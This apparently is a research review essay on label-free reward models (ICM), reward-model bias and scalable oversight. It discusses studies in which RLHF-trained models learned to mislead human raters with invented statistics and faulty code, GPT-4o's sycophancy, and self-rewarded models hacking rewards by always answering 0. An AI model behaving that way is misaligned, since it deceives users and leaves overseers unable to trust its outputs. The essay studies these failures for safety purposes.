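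Fast learning also doesn't show whether a reward model has learned quality or predicted approval. A reward with little noise pushes an assistant in a consistent direction, which would speed up real improvement, but an assistant can also quickly learn to write longer answers, as Dubois and colleagues' did. Plotting answer length and factual errors beside the judge's score during training would help distinguish these cases, as would longer runs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) finds limits to how far training can go when a model's reward comes from its own outputs. A separately trained reward model may have different limits, and 250,000 episodes may not be enough to reach them.

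### A reward model as the judge

A judge's score, like a rater's vote, can combine quality with a bias, such as a preference for answers that look thorough. Suppose that during training, one assistant gains 1.2 in quality and 0.3 in apparent thoroughness, while another gains 0.9 and 0.6. Both gain 1.5 in total, so the judge rates them equally, although the first assistant's answers are better. When a reward model scores two assistants as equal on average, either one could therefore have higher-quality answers.

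Whether it did so here depends on what the judges had learned, and little about that is public. Wen and colleagues call the later judge "production-grade" and the earlier one a "preference model". Such models normally learn from labelled preference pairs, but these terms don't show how much of the judges' training data consisted of hurried votes, another language model's choices, expert checks or answers verified by a program.

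The judge could be biased towards either assistant. If it learned from labels like those given to the human-supervised reward model, it should favour the assistant trained to satisfy them, which would make the label-free assistant's tie more impressive. But Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet come from the same developer and probably share much of their pretraining text. If both learned the same default standard for a good answer, the judge should favour the label-free assistant, which was trained on that default. In the June 2025 run, some of the public release's 92% might likewise come from training against reward models similar to the judge.

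Capable judges also sometimes choose attractive wrong answers. On LLMBar's traps, GPT-4 chose the better response 73.1% of the time when Zeng and colleagues asked only which was better. Adding written rules, such as one to prioritise executing the instruction honestly, raised this to 80.8%. Asking GPT-4 to reason before answering, with the same rules, lowered it to 76.6%, because its reasoning was often biased further towards the superficially better response. These results are from 2023, and newer judges may do better, but they show that a judge's verdict depends on how developers define its task as well as on its capability.

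For a developer who wants a cheaper replacement for a production reward model, agreement with that model is a reasonable goal, and the later run is good evidence that ICM comes close. It is much weaker evidence about output quality. On maths and code, the researchers could check the assistants' work without a judge, by comparing final answers with known ones and running the programs. PPE and JudgeBench already use answer keys to test reward models. For the MATH problems in PPE, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses a symbolic solver so that two ways of writing the same number count as equal. Such checks would show whether the label-free assistant solves fewer problems or only writes solutions that the judge scores lower.

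### What blind experts could add

The label-free assistant scored higher on chat and safety, where few requests have an answer key. The best check there would be judgments from people who know the subject, have time to look things up, and don't know which assistant wrote which response.

The test of LLMBar's labels suggests how much this could help. Zeng and colleagues drew 80 pairs at random and gave each to two of the paper's authors, excluding those who had built the benchmark and so knew the intended answers. The two judges agreed on 75 pairs, or 94%. Reported agreement is 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, another set of chat comparisons. LLMBar's higher figure reflects the choice of pairs as well as the judges, since every LLMBar pair is supposed to have an objectively better response. Two assistants of similar ability would produce many pairs in which neither response is objectively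 better.

Experts could first record each response's factual errors, missed instructions and, for safety, needless refusals, and only then say which response they preferred. A separate group of ordinary raters would choose between the same responses in the usual half a minute or so. If ordinary raters preferred the label-free assistant but experts found more errors in its responses, its reward model had probably learned approval at the expense of quality. If experts preferred the label-free assistant but ordinary raters preferred the other one, that would be strong evidence that the reward model had learned quality, because a model that predicted typical approval would be unlikely to produce that result.

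A sample of 400 independent comparisons with no ties would be enough to distinguish the 60% win rate in the June 2025 run from a draw, because the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be 2.5 percentage points. Separate results for chat and safety would require 400 comparisons each. The most useful responses to examine would be those where the judge strongly preferred one assistant and the ordinary raters or experts preferred the other. Anthropic could find these without training anything new if it has kept the two assistants or their responses to the RewardBench prompts.

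## Training on tasks that raters cannot judge

Wen and colleagues designed ICM for tasks that people cannot judge well. Such tasks seldom have an answer key, so it is hard to check whether ICM works on them. One exception is guessing from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it. People do this badly, but the bloggers have stated their gender, so the guesses can be checked.

### Guessing who wrote a blog post

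Wen and colleagues used the Blog Authorship Corpus, an academic collection of posts by bloggers who report their own gender. They paired posts by men with posts by women and asked a Llama base model which post a man was more likely to have written. They wanted to find out how much the model already knew, not to build a better gender detector. Five annotators doing the same task were right on 53.8% of 48 training examples and 60% of 100 test examples. The model scored 79.7% with ICM's labels, compared with 80.5% with correct labels and 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o.

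This is the best evidence that a label-free method can do better than raters, because the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the posts. But it doesn't quite prove that the model did more than predict what people would guess. If 17 people guessed independently, each with a 60% chance of being right on every pair, their majority answer would be right about 80% of the time. Real guessers probably rely on the same few cues, such as a post's topic, so taking the majority would improve on one person's accuracy by less.

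The task also made it easy for ICM to favour the truth over human opinion. If people's errors are random, even a model that knows every author's gender can predict human guesses only 60% of the time. Over 100 pairs, the predictability sum would be about −67 for the human guesses and about −50 for the correct labels, assuming the model predicts the correct labels 80% of the time and its probabilities match its accuracy. Human guesses this close to chance are hard to predict, so a search for predictable labels will tend towards the truth here. Random human errors are therefore much less of a problem for ICM than errors that people share.

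The search may have contributed little. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the base model was already right about 75% of the time with zero-shot prompts, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. They suspect that prompt format explains part of the difference. Correct labels in the prompt raised accuracy only to about 78%, and one round of bootstrapping matched that. Most of the 20-point lead over people therefore seems to come from what the base model could already do. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM with the official code, its labels were about 60% accurate, below the model's zero-shot accuracy with a better prompt.

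### Answers that persuade without being correct

Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the ICM paper, had earlier studied tasks on which raters can be led into the same mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters and had people judge the models' outputs before and after training.

One model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Readers without a time limit had established the correct answers. The other model wrote programs, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test in its set, which contained 34 tests on average. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. In a pilot study for the programming task, people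 typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in its set.

They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and gave ten engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
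|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the change reflects how convincing the errors were. One reader agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. In another case, a faulty program passed every test its evaluator thought of, but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read and the evaluator could quickly find the mistake.

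When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also warn that a developer who checks a few outputs by hand may not notice the problem, since the outputs can mislead the developer just as they mislead raters.

### A reward model that had not read the passage

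The study is less conclusive than these numbers suggest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that in the reading task the reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the passage's opening, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would average at most about 57%, so it had little to gain from being right.

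Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with whole passages and a newer Llama model, which could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The 2024 study's first author told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids. They dispute that this experiment shows how often training on feedback teaches models to mislead people in practice, but not that it can happen.

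The flaw makes the experiment a better guide to tasks that raters can't judge than to ordinary training. A reward model that was not given the passage is much like a rater who cannot follow a proof, because both can only reward arguments that sound right. The corrected run is more hopeful, because once the reward model could compare an answer with the passage, a score learned from ordinary votes made the model more accurate.

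### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

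The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because of the positive results. Users' approval had shaped the model, so OpenAI could not detect the resulting problem by checking whether users approved of the model.

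OpenAI published no measurements of the change and describes its explanation as an early assessment. The case also concerns users' ratings of answers about their own lives, and people may be less critical of flattery directed at them. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction between feedback from users and from paid annotators. A label-free reward model would use neither, but its base model was trained on a great deal of text about what people enjoy hearing.

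*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern in a controlled comparison. Training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which a bias in preference data passes into a reward model and then into an assistant's behaviour.

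### What happens when training selects for a biased reward

Suppose a reward model has learned the score $r = q + b$, where $q$ is a response's quality and $b$ is a bias that raters share. Across an assistant's possible responses to one request, $q$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The assistant writes 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

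The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.77. The score $r$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the chosen response will score about 2.50 above average. Quality and bias contribute equally to the score, so each accounts for half of the gain:

$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \mathbb{E}[b] = \frac{1.77 \times \sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 1.25$$

Selecting on quality alone would have raised quality by 1.77. The table adds a case with random error $e$, which also has a standard deviation of 1, and a case in which the reward depends only weakly on quality.

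| Score used to choose from 16 responses | Average gain in quality | Average gain in bias |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | 1.77 | 0 |
| $q + b$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $q + b + e$ | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| $0.2q + b$ | 0.35 | 1.73 |

A reward model trained on a limited number of human votes resembles the third row, because it has learned some of the raters' random errors along with their shared bias. A label-free reward model that predicts what raters would typically prefer leaves out the random errors $e$ but keeps the shared bias $b$, because the base model has learned to predict that bias. This moves it up to the second row, and the assistant's answers become both better and more biased.

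The last row is more accurate for tasks that raters can hardly judge. Quality barely affects their votes, so a reward model that predicts those votes will select almost entirely for appearance. The score still rises by 1.80, and a developer who looks only at the score can't tell that most of the increase is bias.

Choosing from 16 responses is a mild form of optimisation. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant, so it can find responses that would never have appeared among those 16. In the invented example, quality and bias would both keep rising however long the search went on. But a real assistant may reach the limit of its ability to solve a problem and still find new ways to make a wrong solution look right.

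### Rewarding agreement until accuracy falls

Researchers can observe this kind of failure in mathematics, where they have the answers but can withhold them from training. In one common method, they have a model answer the same problem several times and reward each answer that matches the most common one. This requires no labels, but it relies on the majority usually being right.

Training without labels often works at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems roughly doubled at the best point in training. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model wrote its own problems and answered them. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Part of the gain came from learning to format answers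 correctly. A comparison run that rewarded only the format reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations, which is more than two-thirds of the improvement on equations.

If training goes on long enough, accuracy can fall while the reward keeps rising. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether 1,001 is prime. "Yes" is then the majority in about 79% of samples of 15 answers, so training usually rewards the mistake. Once the model says "yes" 70% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 95% of samples. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is correct. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats the process as a race between the leading answers and shows that chance affects which one wins.

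The model can also learn to give the same answer every time without solving the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model after 846 steps of training on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel. Every sampled answer was 0, so all of them earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapse this way do about as well on other tasks as before, probably because the damage is mostly in the final answer rather than the reasoning.

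Agreement among a model's answers is a poor measure of progress. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition problems gave consistent answers sooner when rewarded for matching its most common answer than when rewarded for correct answers, but without a matching gain in accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether collapse is avoidable. He et al. conclude that every reward based on a model's own confidence or agreement amplifies what the model already prefers, and that training will eventually collapse whatever the settings. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes collapse as depending on training conditions. It cites a finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. A change that makes the model give one answer to everything raises the reward on all the problems at once,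 so they reinforce one another. When the researchers removed this shared direction of change, collapse stopped. ICM's asymmetry rule has a similar effect because it prevents the model from labeling everything "True". *Collective Dynamics* also identifies conditions under which adding problems no longer causes collapse.

Individual wrong votes may do less harm than expected. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of problems share a component. Errors that don't share one push the model in different directions and largely cancel, while a shared component accumulates.

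*RESTRAIN* (2025) reduces the risk of collapse by giving weight to less common answers, penalising low-confidence responses, and discounting problems on which the model's answers vary widely. Training became more stable and results on hard mathematics and science improved. But none of these measures would correct a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

A reward model trained on ICM's labels usually stays fixed while the assistant trains, so the assistant can't raise its reward just by making its answers agree with each other, and it would probably not start answering 0 to everything. It could still learn to produce whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly, which would be harder to notice than an answer that gives a wheel's top speed as 0.

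### When nobody has the correct labels

In all these experiments, researchers discovered the collapse by comparing the answers with an answer key they had withheld. The developers who most need label-free methods would have no such key. Canavan and colleagues call the resulting danger "silent" failure. They give the example of a developer who uses unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. If the method labels by the wrong feature, its labels may still look coherent, and nobody will know until something goes badly wrong.

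Canavan and colleagues also tested methods on training data that was nearly all of one kind, as it might be when a developer is looking for rare misconduct. They used safe and malicious sequences of computer commands and measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them ranked more than 75% of such pairs correctly. A developer who didn't know how many malicious examples the data contained would have no warning of this low accuracy.

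### A written constitution

If ICM labelled responses by a constitution, as Wen and colleagues suggest, people could settle questions that "more helpful and harmless" leaves open. They could write, for example, that a hedged correct answer is better than a confident wrong one, which directly opposes one of the raters' known biases. Wen and colleagues have not published a test of whether such a rule would change ICM's labels. In the stress tests with political statements, rewording the question usually did not change which feature the labels followed, so a written rule might fail too. People also can't write rules against biases that nobody has discovered.

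When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o, it had a similar document, the Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy in its models. The rule didn't prevent the problem because training rewarded other behaviour and no pre-release test measured whether the model complied. Developers who write a constitution still need evidence that the reward model has learned it.

### A few expert labels

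Expert labels can provide some of that evidence. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* recommends using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, before accuracy collapses. Shrivastava and colleagues object that a method meant to work without labels can't assume such a set exists. This is a fair criticism of how researchers compare methods, but a developer who can get a few labels has no reason not to use them.

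The choice of examples matters more than their number. If quality and approval differ on a fifth of pairs, only about ten of 50 randomly chosen pairs will help distinguish them. It would be better to collect quick votes on a larger set, then have experts label the same pairs carefully, and test the reward model on the pairs where the votes and expert labels disagree. Experts would need to judge about 500 pairs to find 100 useful ones, but 500 is still far fewer than an ordinary reward model needs for training.

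Such a test works only for tasks that experts can judge. Developers might extend it by giving raters much less time or information than the experts have, so that the raters have as much difficulty judging the task as experts would have with a harder one. A reward model whose scores consistently matched the experts' judgments rather than the raters' would pass a relevant test. Its errors might still change on problems that the experts could not solve, and developers would have no labels for detecting that change.

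### Labels from easy tasks

Correct labels are easy to get for simple tasks, and a model trained on them might apply the same concept to harder ones. In the test with computer commands, a probe trained only on comparisons between numbers did better than any other label-free method when malicious sequences were scarce. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. The imbalance couldn't bias the probe because it wasn't trained on the unbalanced data.

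With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached only 67%, although CCS reached 75% on balanced data. The method also failed several other stress tests, including the one on political truth. In a comment on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues, a respondent who was about to publish related results wrote that training on easy data doesn't work well if the hard data are different enough.

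Labels from easy tasks could help a model tell truth from popular opinion only if they covered some questions that people often get wrong but can settle by checking, such as whether 1,001 is prime. If a reward model trained to reject some common misconceptions also rejected very different ones, it would have learned something more general than a list of corrections. However, developers could only include misconceptions that someone had already found.

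### Help for the people who check

People may be able to judge harder work if AI systems help them, an approach called "scalable oversight". A system might split a task into smaller parts, write tests for a program, criticise an answer or argue against another system in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues hope people would use such methods to check a model's reading of a constitution.

Giving raters tools is not enough by itself. The students in the 2024 study could run each program and write their own tests. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Wen, Zhong and colleagues note that most research on assisted checking does not test its methods on subtle, misleading errors, although one early project on AI criticism did. They also tried to detect misleading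 programs automatically, but a probe that had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly did little better than chance on programs that misled people without anyone intending it.

An assistant may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Chen and colleagues chose not to have one copy of a model try to match another copy's answers, because both would be equally likely to make an error and their agreement would prove little. For programs, they had the model write tests instead, since testing a program can be easier than writing it. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. An assistant is therefore most useful when it gives people something they can verify, such as an input that makes a program fail or the fact that 7 × 143 is 1,001, and much less useful when it gives a second opinion from the same base model.

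### Optimism and caution

Wen and colleagues expect label-free methods to become more useful as models improve. On TruthfulQA, ICM did somewhat worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about equally well with a 70-billion-parameter one. They take this as a sign that elicitation improves with the base model. The evidence is limited, because the consistency rule for that benchmark relied on the answer key and the comparison of Claude reward models showed the opposite trend. Wen and colleagues also think ICM, combined with a constitution and human checks, could help align systems that people can no longer supervise directly.

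Roger, who worked on ICM, also co-authored the two follow-up studies, which are much more cautious. Shrivastava and colleagues see "no strong reason" to expect their simple techniques to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful base models. Canavan and colleagues found no technique that reliably passed their stress tests, but they don't conclude that label-free methods can't work. They recommend testing these methods on data with the difficulties developers will meet in practice, and warn that passing even their own tests would not guarantee success elsewhere.

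The two groups disagree more about which results count as progress than about the goal. Wen and colleagues emphasise how closely ICM matches correct labels on standard benchmarks. Shrivastava and colleagues reply that simple methods also come close to correct labels on some of these benchmarks, so closing the gap is "not a very high bar". One commenter on their post worried that developers would add just enough training data to pass the latest test and then declare the problem solved. The person who replied said it would be exciting if a technique solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between the tests and reality.
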